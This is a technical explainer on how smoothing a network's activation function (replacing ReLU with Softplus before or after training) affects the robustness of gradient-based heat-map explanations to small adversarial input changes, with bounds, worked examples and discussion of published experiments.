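# Smoothing a neural network's activations after or before training: effects on the robustness of its explanations

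## Why can a tiny change to an input overturn a network's explanation?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a score for each possible category. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) are learned from labelled examples. Researchers don't write the rule that separates a cat from a dog, and they can't simply read it off the weights after training. They have therefore built explanation methods, which produce a heat map showing which pixels mattered for the classification. A doctor can then check whether a "malignant" classification depends on the suspicious tissue or on something irrelevant at the edge of the scan.

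The heat map that explains a network's prediction can change completely when the picture changes by an amount too small to see, even though the prediction stays the same. One remedy is to smooth the network's activation function, a small non-linear step repeated throughout the network. Engineers can do this after training or build in the smoother function before training starts.

### From pixels to a heat map

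Write x for the input, a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. The network turns x into one raw score per class, the logits z, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, a thesis on medical imaging, Carloni (2025) gives a practical reason for working with probabilities instead of a bare label, which is that probabilities are differentiable and so allow gradient-based training. The gradient is the list of derivatives of an output with respect to each input number. Each derivative measures how fast the output would rise or fall if that number changed slightly and the others stayed fixed.

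An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the network's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes these scores as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a single prediction among the features. The simplest attribution is the plain gradient, which papers call VanillaGrad. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman proposed it for deep image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), using one backward pass through the network to compute the scores for every pixel. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still starts from this method, in which the bright pixels are those where a small change would most change the class score.

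Raw gradient maps are noisy, and several popular methods build on them:

- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference picture (often all zeros) to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse map.
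- SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over a few dozen copies of the picture with random noise added.

### The kink in ReLU

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum and passes it through an activation function. Without the activation function, the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula. The common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and jumps to 1 for positive inputs.

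The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear. The input space divides into a huge number of regions, and the gradient is constant within each region but jumps at the borders.

For positive inputs, the network g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) returns the larger of the two. At (1.001, 1.000) its gradient is (1, 0), so all the credit goes to the first feature. Moving to (1.000, 1.001) changes each feature by only 0.001 and leaves the output at 1.001, but the gradient becomes (0, 1) and all the credit goes to the second feature. The gradient changes because the first ReLU switches off when x₁ falls below x₂. A real network has many thousands of ReLUs, so any given picture is close to many points where one of them switches on or off.

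### The attack

An ordinary adversarial example is a picture with a small, deliberate perturbation that makes the network choose the wrong label. In an attack on explanations, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that is too small to notice, keeps the label the same and the network's output nearly fixed, and moves the attribution as far as possible or to a place the attacker chooses.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how far this can go. They took VGG-16, an image network that others had already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and ran 100 trials for each of six explanation methods. Every trial drew two photos at random. The heat map of one photo became the target h_t, and the attack then adjusted the pixels of the other photo to minimise

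‖h(x′) − h_t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the heat map, g the network's output and x′ the altered photo. The first term pulls the heat map towards the target. The second holds the output in place, and the constant γ sets how much that matters. In this way a photo of a dog acquired the heat map of a cat. In another example the heat map became a line of text announcing that someone had manipulated it. The predicted class survived in every trial, and the median change in the output was of the order of 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures.

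To minimise the first term, the attacker needs the derivative of a gradient, which is a second derivative of the network. This is a problem with ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with Softplus, a smooth curve that follows it closely, computed the perturbation on the smoothed network, and tested the resulting image on the original ReLU network. Their paper uses post-training smoothing to build the attack and also proposes it as a defence.

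Even random changes to an input can alter an explanation substantially. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had earlier tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photos on a smaller network. When they randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 intensity steps as a baseline, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000. Their deliberate attacks changed the explanations far more. In one case, the heat map for a trailer truck moved to the cloud above it. Integrated gradients was more robust than the other methods in that comparison, but the attacks changed its heat maps too.

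Ghorbani and colleagues rightly reject the conclusion that the explanation methods are broken. The plain gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, and it does so correctly both before and after the perturbation. The two maps differ because the network responds differently at the two points. If so, averaging the maps leaves the cause in place, and a lasting fix has to change the function that the network computes. Whether the more stable map also better reflects what the deployed network uses (its faithfulness) is a separate question.

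The problem persists in newer networks than the ones these groups studied. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) changed explanations for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer in a single step, without access to the weights. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted manipulation of explanation maps for CLIP, a model that links images with text.

### Curvature is the cause

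The gradient is a slope, so what makes it change is bending. For a smooth score S, a first-order expansion gives

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²S/∂x_i∂x_j. The change in the explanation is roughly the Hessian times the perturbation. If S is linear then H is zero, the gradient is the same everywhere, and no attack on it can succeed. A steep function is no problem in itself. On a perfectly even slope the direction of "uphill" is the same wherever one stands, however steep the slope. The trouble comes from ground that buckles.

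The expansion holds only for very small steps. To cover longer ones, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) follows a path from the original input to the altered one and adds up the Hessian's contribution at each point. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds some number H* along the path, the gradient cannot change by more than H* times the path's length. Because the attacker chooses the path, the defender can only try to lower H*, which is the purpose of smoothing the activation.

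This account is harder to apply to ReLU networks. Inside a region, the Hessian of a logit is exactly zero, so the formula correctly predicts no change for a step that stays inside the region. The function bends only at the borders, where its gradient jumps and the second derivative does not exist. Dombrowski and colleagues include this curvature by treating the second derivative of ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike with a finite area.

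*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) instead computes attributions from the log-probability l_i = z_i − ln Σ_j e^(z_j) rather than the logit z_i. Softmax is curved, so the second derivatives are not zero even in a ReLU network, and an attack can run on the network directly without a smooth copy. This is cleaner, because the attack targets the network in use. The drawback is probably that the derivatives guiding the attack reflect the curvature of softmax but not the kinks in ReLU, so the attack may change the explanation less than a well-equipped opponent could.

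An attacker does much better than chance because it can make the effects of many small input changes add up. Ghorbani and colleagues work through the simplest case, a score S = g(w·x) that depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. A perturbation δ changes each gradient entry by the fraction (w·δ)g″/g′, so the size of the change depends on w·δ. Suppose that the weights all have the same magnitude and a total length of 1, and that each input may move by ε. If the attacker matches the sign of each input's change to the sign of its weight, w·δ equals ε times the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388ε for the picture with 150,528 numbers. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel and the typical size of w·δ is only about ε.

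This example cannot show credit moving from one feature to another. It has a single weighted sum, so the gradient always points along w, and the heat map brightens or dims as a whole while its pattern stays the same. Moving credit between features requires at least two directions, as in the two-input network.

A network with stable labels can still have unstable explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that most changes the explanation and the direction that most changes the prediction, using 1,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 collection. The two directions can be at right angles, in which case protecting the network against changes in one does not protect it against changes in the other.

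### Measuring robustness

Attribution robustness is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly and the output stays nearly the same. Researchers measure it in two main ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

Pearson correlation compares two heat maps pixel by pixel after subtracting each map's mean. A value of 1 means the maps differ at most in brightness and contrast, and a value near 0 means they have no linear relation. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and used this measure to compare the heat maps from before and after. When the noise had a standard deviation between 0.5% and 2.5% of the input range, the correlation dropped sharply while the network's accuracy fell only slightly.

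The sensitivity R of Mehrpanah and colleagues is the largest change in the direction of an attribution that an attack finds within a small radius. For an attribution e it is

R = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ ‖e(x)/‖e(x)‖ − e(x′)/‖e(x′)‖‖ − γ‖l − l′‖ ]

with x′ = x + δ, and with l and l′ the log-probabilities before and after. Dividing each map by its own length removes overall brightness, which viewers never see anyway, since software rescales heat maps before showing them. What remains is the distance between two arrows of length 1. If the angle between them is α, that distance is 2 sin(α/2). Lower values mean a more robust explanation.

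| Angle between the two maps | R, ignoring the penalty | Cosine of the angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 6° | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 20° | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 35° | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0 |
| 180° | 2.00 | −1 |

The two maps for the two-input network above are 90° apart, so its R would be 1.41. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, two unrelated maps are also very nearly 90° apart, so a value around 1.4 means nothing of the original explanation is left. The cosine column equals the Pearson correlation when both maps have a mean of zero. Converting published correlations into R is still unsafe, because some groups discard the signs first. In their 2019 attack, Dombrowski and colleagues summed absolute values over the colour channels before comparing maps.

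The last term in R is a penalty for changing the output. Without it, an attack could score well by pushing the picture into another class, where the explanation should be different anyway. The penalty is weak, however. Mehrpanah and colleagues set γ to 0.0001, on the grounds that the input has far more dimensions than there are classes. A drastic shift in the output, of length 10 in the log-probabilities, then adds a penalty of only 0.001. The radius is therefore the main limit on how much the output changes. They fix it at 1 after rescaling the inputs to unit variance, which for a picture of this size comes to about 0.0026 standard deviations per number.

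Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to treating two inputs as similar because they look similar. In their example, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value left about half of the noisy copies misclassified, and at 0.06 the share rose to 85%. They count two inputs as similar only if the logit of the predicted class also stays within a fixed bound, so that instability in the network is not attributed to the attribution method. Their objection matters most for ranking attribution methods and less for comparing activation functions, where the network itself is what the change is meant to improve. Even there, allowing the output to vary more makes the result harder to interpret.

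R describes the worst case, which matters if somebody has a motive to mislead, while correlation under random noise describes the average case, which matters for sensor noise and compression. Given the factor of several hundred above, a network can do well on average and badly in the worst case. R may also understate the worst case, since a stronger attack might find a larger change. Mehrpanah and colleagues say that the absolute values may vary with the attack's settings while the overall trends hold, so it makes sense to compare values of R only within one set-up.

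### Two words with two meanings

Mehrpanah and colleagues use "activation regularization" to mean choosing a smoother activation function while keeping the ordinary training loss. The name is unfortunate because regularization usually means adding a penalty to that loss, so a reader could easily think the method penalizes large activations.

Post-hoc activation regularization replaces a trained network's activation function with a smoother one and leaves the weights unchanged. Ante-hoc activation regularization chooses the smoother function before training, so the network learns its weights with that function.

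Other work on explanations uses "post-hoc" and "ante-hoc" differently. Carloni uses "post-hoc" for methods that explain a finished model from outside, including saliency maps and Grad-CAM, and "ante-hoc" for models that are interpretable by design, such as networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with learned prototypes. Both usages can apply to one experiment, since a plain-gradient map of a network trained with Softplus from the start is a post-hoc explanation of a network with ante-hoc activation regularization.

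## How does the steepness of Softplus limit the change in an explanation?

Softplus replaces the corner of ReLU with a curve, and one number, the steepness β, sets how tight the curve is:

s(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

Well to the left of zero, Softplus is almost 0, and well to the right it is almost x, just like ReLU. The two differ only around zero. A gradient explanation depends on slopes, so the derivatives matter more here than the function itself. The first derivative is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1:

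s′(x) = σ(βx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βx))

The second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, is

s″(x) = β σ(βx) (1 − σ(βx))

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The sigmoid equals 1/2 at x = 0, so s″ reaches its maximum of β/4 at x = 0, which is also where ReLU has its kink.

Lowering β spreads Softplus's bend over a wider range of inputs, but the total change in slope stays the same. The slope still rises from 0 to 1, so the area under s″ is 1 for every β.

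| β | Largest second derivative | Width over which the slope goes from 0.1 to 0.9 | Largest gap to ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 8.8 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4.4 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.044 | 0.0069 |
| ∞ (ReLU) | infinite | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from a rearrangement that Wiemann, Kneib and Hambuckers (2021), in *Using the Softplus Function to Construct Alternative Link Functions in Generalized Linear Models and Beyond*, use for statistical regression:

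s(x) = max(0, x) + (1/β) ln(1 + e^(−β|x|))

Softplus, ln(1 + e^(βx))/β, can be rewritten as ReLU(x) + ln(1 + e^(−β|x|))/β. The second term is largest at x = 0, where it equals ln(2)/β. The rewritten form also avoids the overflow that occurs in the original when, for example, β = 10 and x = 9, because e^90 is too large for 32-bit floating point.

As β approaches zero, the bend in Softplus becomes so wide that every realistic input falls in the middle of it, where the function is nearly the straight line x/2 plus a large constant. The whole network is then nearly linear, so its explanation is stable but it can compute very little. Any useful β is a compromise between this nearly linear function and the sharp kink of ReLU.

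### The bound from geometry

Dombrowski and colleagues derived their first bound in 2019 from the geometry of surfaces. The inputs that give the network the same output form a surface, which is a contour line when there are two input features, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who holds the output fixed has to move along this surface, so the explanation changes direction only as fast as the surface curves.

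Let n(x) = ∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖ be the gradient rescaled to length 1. For two inputs p and q on the same contour, the theorem gives

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d(p, q) ≤ βC d(p, q)

Here d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the contour, λ_max is the contour's largest curvature near p, and C is a constant that depends on the weights. The left-hand side is the same distance between arrows of length 1 that appears in the sensitivity R.

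β enters through the chain rule. Differentiating a network twice gives a sum of terms, and in each term exactly one layer contributes its second derivative, which is proportional to β. The other layers contribute first derivatives, which never exceed 1, and weights. The input Hessian therefore stays below β times a constant C̃ built from the weights.

The contour's curvature is the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, because the same sideways change turns a short gradient vector further than a long one. If the gradient's length is always at least c, the curvature is at most βC̃/c, so C is C̃/c. Adding up the curvature along the path gives the theorem.

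The theorem has fairly demanding assumptions:

- The two inputs have exactly the same output. Real attacks keep it only approximately the same.
- The gradient has a minimum length c > 0 on the part of the contour in question. Where the gradient nearly vanishes, its direction can swing round freely and the bound is worthless.
- That part of the contour is in one piece, so that a route between the inputs exists.

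The theorem also uses distance along a contour, whereas an attacker cares about distance in pixel values. If the contour winds, two pictures with similar pixel values can be far apart along it, and the theorem then allows a large change in the explanation.

C also depends on β. The weights fix C̃, but c, the minimum gradient length of the smoothed network, changes with β, so halving β does not exactly halve the bound. If smoothing makes the contributions of different units cancel, the gradient gets shorter, which offsets part of the reduction in the bound.

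### The bound from the weights

The 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues drops the requirement of equal outputs. It keeps the path argument, in which the ceiling H* on the Hessian limits the change per unit of distance, and computes H* from the weights. For a fully connected Softplus network with L layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the result is

H* = (β/4) Σ_m ( ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖W_m‖² · ‖W_(m+1)‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ )

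where m runs over the layers and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a layer. Each term stands for the bending in one layer m. The layers below m appear squared because both derivatives have to pass through them to reach the input. The layers above appear once.

β enters this formula to the first power, while the weights enter to much higher powers. In a network with six layers, halving β halves the bound. Halving every weight divides it by at least 128.

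This version bounds the change in the raw gradient, so it needs no minimum gradient length c. However, it does not directly bound the change in the rescaled heat map that a viewer sees. Bounding the change in the gradient's direction requires dividing by the gradient's length, which makes c necessary again.

Both bounds go to infinity as β does, because the explanation's rate of change diverges at the kinks of a ReLU network. The explanation itself changes by only a finite amount across each kink, so Dombrowski and colleagues treat ReLU separately. They show that, along a path of constant output, the squared change in the gradient is at most the product of all the squared weight norms, added up once for each kink on the path. This bound depends on how many kinks the attacker can cross and how large the weights are, but not on β.

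### Two units, worked through

The smallest useful example has two units that each read one input:

f(x) = s(x₁) + s(x₂)

Compare the inputs A = (0.1, −0.1) and B = (−0.1, 0.1). Swapping the two coordinates does not change the sum, so the output is the same at A and B for any activation. The penalty in R for changing the output is zero, and what remains is the distance between the two rescaled gradients. (R proper is the maximum over all inputs in a small radius. The values below are for this one pair.)

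With ReLU, only the first unit is on at A, so the gradient is (1, 0). At B it is (0, 1), so all the credit has moved from the first feature to the second. Both gradients already have length 1, and the distance between them is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41.

With Softplus at β = 10, the slopes at A are σ(1) = 0.731 and σ(−1) = 0.269. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The gradients are (0.731, 0.269) at A and (0.269, 0.731) at B.
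2. Their difference is (0.462, −0.462), which has length 0.462 × √2 = 0.654.
3. Each gradient has length √(0.731² + 0.269²) = 0.779.
4. Dividing gives R = 0.654/0.779 = 0.84, an angle of about 50°.

At β = 1 the slopes are σ(0.1) = 0.525 and σ(−0.1) = 0.475. Each gradient has length 0.708 and the difference between them has length 0.071, so R is 0.10 and the angle between the gradients is about 6°.

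The Hessian of f has s″(x₁) and s″(x₂) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is at most √2 × β/4. The straight line from A to B has length 0.2 × √2. The raw gradient can therefore change by at most the product of the two, 0.1β.

| Activation | Gradient at A | Change in the raw gradient | Bound on that change | R for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | 1.41 | none | 1.41 |
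| β = 100 | (1.000, 0.000) | 1.41 | 10 | 1.41 |
| β = 10 | (0.731, 0.269) | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| β = 1 | (0.525, 0.475) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The bound is fairly close to the true change at β = 1. At β = 100 it is useless because it exceeds 1.41, and no two gradients of this function can differ by more than that.

The example also shows why the 2019 theorem measures distance along the contour. The straight line from A to B passes through (0, 0), where the ReLU output is 0 instead of 0.1. To keep the output at 0.1, an attacker has to go from A up to (0.1, 0), diagonally to (0, 0.1), and left to B. This route is 0.34 long, compared with 0.28 for the straight line, and the gradient turns by 45° at each corner. Smoothing rounds off the corners and shortens the route.

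For this pair R has a closed form. If a is the size of the coordinates (here 0.1) and t = tanh(βa/2), then

R = 2t / √(1 + t²)

Stability depends only on the product βa. A Softplus with β = 10 is as stable against coordinates of 0.01 as one with β = 1 is against coordinates of 0.1. Whether a given β is small or large therefore depends on how far the attacker can move a unit's input. The explanation is stable if that distance is much less than roughly 1/β.

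Smoothing also changes the function. At A, the ReLU version outputs 0.1, while the Softplus version outputs 0.16 at β = 10 and 1.39 at β = 1. Training with Softplus can adjust the network's constants to account for this difference, but replacing the activation after training leaves them unchanged.

### A lower ceiling is not a lower value

In 2019 Dombrowski and colleagues proved that a smaller β lowers an upper bound on how much an explanation can change. The actual change can be anywhere below that bound, so of two networks, the one with the smaller bound can still have the larger change. Their statement that smaller values of β "provably result in increased robustness" is therefore too strong.

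The two-unit function is enough to show it. Move both inputs away from the kinks and compare (0.5, 0.3) with (0.3, 0.5). The outputs are again identical. With ReLU both units are on at both inputs, the gradient is (1, 1) each time, and R for the pair is exactly 0. Softplus does worse at every β:

| Activation | R for (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5) |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 |
| β = 10 | 0.04 |
| β = 5 | 0.12 |
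| β = 1 | 0.08 |

Lowering β from 10 to 5 halves the bound but triples the actual change. At β = 10, both inputs lie almost entirely on the straight part of the curve. At β = 5, the bend is wide enough to reach them, and it becomes gentle enough to offset its greater width only at still lower values of β.

ReLU is the most robust choice here, even though it has no finite Softplus-type bound. Real inputs in a large network are rarely this far from every kink, so the example is not an argument for ReLU. It does mean that the average effect of β on a trained network has to be measured, and those measurements come later.

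For deep networks, the upper bound is also too high to certify an explanation. One of the networks that Dombrowski and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images in 2020 has six layers of weights, β = 10 and an average weight norm of 11.2. If every layer had that norm, the formula for H* would give about 10¹³, whereas the measured size of the Hessian, averaged over inputs, was 92. The comparison is rough, because the formula covers the worst input and applies to fully connected layers, while four of these six are convolutional. The formula is still useful for identifying which quantities to reduce.

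A further gap opens up with the attributions of Mehrpanah and colleagues, who differentiate log-probabilities and not logits. Write J for the matrix of logit gradients, p for the vector of class probabilities and H(z_j) for the Hessian of logit j. The Hessian of the log-probability of class i is then

H(z_i) − Σ_j p_j H(z_j) − Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The first two terms contain second derivatives of the activation, so a smaller β can shrink them. The third term contains only first derivatives. It comes from softmax and is present even in a purely linear network. An attack free to shift the class probabilities can exploit this term at any β. This is a reason to expect measured values of R to stop falling at some point as β decreases, even where the bounds above keep shrinking in proportion to β.

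Measured sensitivity is also inexact, because a low R may mean either a flat network or a poor attack. The bound helps distinguish them only if it is close to the measured value, which it never is in a deep network.

### Smoothing as averaging over noise

For a single unit, averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, is nearly equivalent to smoothing the activation.

Suppose that random noise ε with density p(ε) is added to the input of a ReLU. The average output is

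∫ p(ε) ReLU(x − ε) dε

We can find the noise density p that turns this average into Softplus by setting the average equal to s(x) and differentiating both sides twice. The second derivative of ReLU is a spike at zero, so the second derivative of the average is p(x), and therefore p(x) = s″(x). This is a valid density because s″ is positive and the area under it is 1. It is the density of the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution.

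In the worked example, the first unit's slope at A was 0.731 with β = 10. This means that if logistic noise is added to the input of a ReLU unit at 0.1, the unit is on in 73.1% of the noisy copies. The smoothed gradient (0.731, 0.269) gives how often each unit is on, while the plain ReLU gradient shows only whether each unit is on at one exact point.

Dombrowski and colleagues approximate the logistic noise by normal noise with standard deviation

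ln(2) √(2π) / β ≈ 1.74/β

The paper calls this number a variance, but it is a standard deviation, equal to 1.74 at β = 1 and 0.17 at β = 10. One can derive the formula by requiring the smoothed ReLU to have the same height at zero as Softplus. Normal noise with standard deviation τ raises the average output of a ReLU at zero to τ/√(2π), and Softplus has height ln(2)/β there, so τ = √(2π) ln(2)/β. The exact standard deviation of the logistic noise is slightly larger, π/(√3 β), or about 1.81/β.

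Their theorem covers a network with one unit, g(x) = ReLU(w·x). Averaging its gradient over noise of steepness β gives the gradient of a Softplus unit with steepness β/‖w‖. The weights scale the noise before it reaches the unit, and wider noise makes the bend gentler. Conversely, replacing ReLU with a Softplus of steepness β corresponds to input noise of about 1.74/(β‖w‖). For a unit with a weight norm of 10, β = 1 corresponds to input noise of only 0.17.

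The proof has a small flaw. It adds independent logistic noise to every input and then treats the noise along w as logistic too. A weighted sum of logistic variables has the right spread but is not exactly logistic, so the result is approximate when w mixes several inputs. Normal noise would avoid this problem, but the smoothed activation would then not be exactly Softplus.

No theorem equates SmoothGrad with Softplus in deeper networks. SmoothGrad adds noise once, at the input, so the same noise affects every unit, whereas Softplus in effect gives each unit in every layer its own noise. Dombrowski and colleagues still found that the two produce similar-looking maps in deep networks. Softplus needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad usually takes 10 to 50.

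Averaging a function over noise blurs it, which removes fine detail. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by treating Softplus as ReLU blurred with a normal curve. Fine detail matters so much for explanations because differentiation amplifies it. A ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 1,000 changes a network's output by at most 0.001, but it changes the slope by up to 1 and the second derivative by up to 1,000. An attacker can therefore exploit ripples that barely affect the output.

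The 2025 paper argues that a network trained with the blurred activation has weaker high frequencies than one trained with ReLU, and that this makes its heat maps for images less grainy. The argument relies on a theory of extremely wide networks, and the paper advises caution where that theory describes real networks poorly. In its experiments, the share of fine detail in the heat maps did rise with β, on average, on all four image collections tested.

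### Larger weights can undo the smoothing

The closed form for the two-unit example depends on β only through βa. An attacker can make a larger, but so can the network, by multiplying its inputs. For any c > 0,

(1/c) s_β(cz) = (1/c)(1/β) ln(1 + e^(βcz)) = (1/(cβ)) ln(1 + e^((cβ)z)) = s_(cβ)(z)

where the subscript gives the steepness. A Softplus with steepness β becomes one with steepness cβ if the weights going in are c times larger and the weights coming out c times smaller. Take the two-unit network with β = 1, multiply both inputs by 10 and divide the output by 10. It now computes exactly the same function as the network with β = 10, and R for A and B goes back up from 0.10 to 0.84.

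A deep network needs surprisingly little change to compensate for a different β. A β = 1 network behaves exactly like a given β = 10 network if it uses the same weights, but with those in the first layer multiplied by 10 and those in the last divided by 10. The weights in between stay the same because each layer passes the factor of 10 on to the next. The biases (the constants added in each layer) are multiplied by 10 in every layer except the last. Dombrowski and colleagues give this recipe for any pair of β values.

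So fixing β does not restrict what a network can compute. A network with β = 1 and unlimited weights can imitate one with β = 1,000, including its sharp bends. Rescaling the weights cannot make ReLU sharper or smoother, since (1/c) ReLU(cz) = ReLU(z) for any c > 0.

The weight bound is consistent with this identity. If the last layer is linear, multiplying the first layer by 10 multiplies every term by 100, and dividing the last layer and β by 10 returns each term to its original value. The identity also extends bounds derived for one β to any other, such as the separate limit that *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) derives on the sensitivity of the plain gradient for Softplus networks with β = 1 and no biases.

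Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that training restored the lost steepness in their CIFAR-10 networks. With nothing in training to keep the weights small, the average weight norm was 30.0 at β = 10, 28.7 at β = 5, 27.8 at β = 1 and 28.8 at β = 0.5. Full compensation would have required a first layer twenty times larger at β = 0.5 than at β = 10, and a much smaller last layer. As β fell by a factor of 20, the average size of the Hessian fell by a factor of 13, from 504 to 39, so most of the smoothing remained.

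In the same networks, changing the weights also had a large effect on curvature. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. At β = 10, a fairly strong weight decay reduced the average weight norm from 30.0 to 4.8 and the Hessian from 504 to 9.5. This made the network flatter than the one with β = 0.5 and no weight decay, so ranking the two by β alone would put their curvature in the wrong order.

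This evidence comes from one small architecture and one training recipe. ResNet-50, one of the two networks in the main experiments of Mehrpanah and colleagues, contains batch normalization, which rescales each unit's input to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a learned factor. The rescaling cancels the size of the weights before it, so their size has little effect. The learned factor sets the scale instead, and doubling it doubles the network's effective β.

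## What happens when the activation is swapped after training?

Replacing ReLU with Softplus in a trained network takes a few lines of code and no new data. Researchers do it for three purposes, and papers often treat a result for one as if it held for the others. The purposes differ in which network makes the predictions and which one the heat map describes.

| Purpose of the swap | Network that predicts | Network whose gradient gives the heat map |
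|---|---|---|
| Explaining with a smoothed copy | ReLU | Softplus |
| Deploying the smoothed network | Softplus | Softplus |
| Attacking through a smoothed copy | ReLU | ReLU (the Softplus copy only guides the attacker's search) |

### Explaining with a smoothed copy

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed swapping the activation only when producing explanations, a method they called β-smoothing. The ReLU network still classifies the images, while a Softplus copy with the same weights produces the heat maps, so the swap doesn't affect accuracy. They recommend setting Softplus's β parameter to around one.

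They tested β-smoothing on the plain gradient, integrated gradients and four other methods:

- Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input feature.
- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through an activation.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, in proportion to what each contributed.
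- Pattern attribution multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data before propagating backwards.

In one experiment, Dombrowski and colleagues tested an attack by someone who did not know about the defence. After the attack had given one photo the heat map of another, they recomputed the heat map with smaller and smaller β. As β fell, its correlation with the attacker's target dropped and its correlation with the original explanation rose. The paper plots but does not tabulate these correlations for the plain gradient and LRP, and reports the same effect for all six methods.

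This is weak evidence of robustness because the attacker had tuned the perturbation to a network with sharp bends, and almost any change to that network might stop the perturbation from working. A second experiment is more informative because the attacker targeted the smoothed explanation directly. Across 100 attempts with β = 0.8, the resulting heat maps mostly resembled the target less than those from attacks on the unsmoothed explanation. The altered photos differed from the originals by as much as in those attacks or slightly more, so smaller changes to the photos don't explain the weaker resemblance.

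However, the attacks on smoothed explanations were generally less thorough. Most ran for 500 steps, usually with smaller step sizes, while most attacks on unsmoothed explanations ran for 1,500. Because a smooth function is easier to search, 500 steps may have been enough, but the paper does not establish this. For LRP, both attacks ran for 1,500 steps, and smoothing still helped.

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was about as robust as β-smoothing in these tests but took many times more computation. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) also tests averaging, with noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 0.5 around each CIFAR-10 image. Averaging made both the plain gradient and integrated gradients harder to attack on an ordinary network. It made little difference on networks already trained to resist such attacks,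 and some measures of similarity between pixel rankings did not always improve.

The drawback of β-smoothing is that the heat map can be less faithful to the deployed network, because it is the exact gradient of the smoothed one. Dombrowski and colleagues observe that at small β the gradient maps look more like those of guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, though whether that makes them better is a matter of taste.

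### Why deploying the smoothed network can ruin its predictions

If the Softplus network also makes the predictions, the heat map again describes the network in use. But its weights were learned with ReLU, and Softplus gives a larger output than ReLU for the same input. The difference is ln(2)/β at an input of zero and shrinks on either side. The area between the two curves is π²/(6β²), so halving β quadruples it.

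Suppose a unit's inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Its average output is 0.40 with ReLU and 0.81 with Softplus at β = 1, a shift of about 0.7 times the ReLU output's standard deviation of 0.58. At β = 10, the average is only about 0.0065 higher than with ReLU.

A unit in the next layer adds up many of these outputs, with both positive and negative weights. The shifts and the variations from picture to picture both partly cancel in the sum. If the outputs are independent and the signs of the weights are random, the typical ratio between the shift and the variation stays at 0.7.

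During training, batch normalization would remove such an offset, because it subtracts the average of each unit's input over the current batch of images. A deployed network instead subtracts a stored average, which was computed with ReLU, so the offset passes through the normalization into the next Softplus, which adds another.

In an idealised network of this kind with β = 1, the typical offset grows from 0.7 to about 1.0 after the second layer and 1.2 after the third, measured in the original standard deviations. Meanwhile, the variation between pictures shrinks to about three quarters of its original size. By then the offset, which is the same for every picture, is larger than the differences the classifier depends on. At β = 10, the offset levels off at about 0.02 and does little harm.

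These figures come from a calculation with random weights, not an experiment. Real networks have learned weights, and many have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and can carry an offset past the layers that would have reduced it. Still, the calculation fits the fact that a ResNet-50 can fall to chance accuracy when its activation is swapped in this way.

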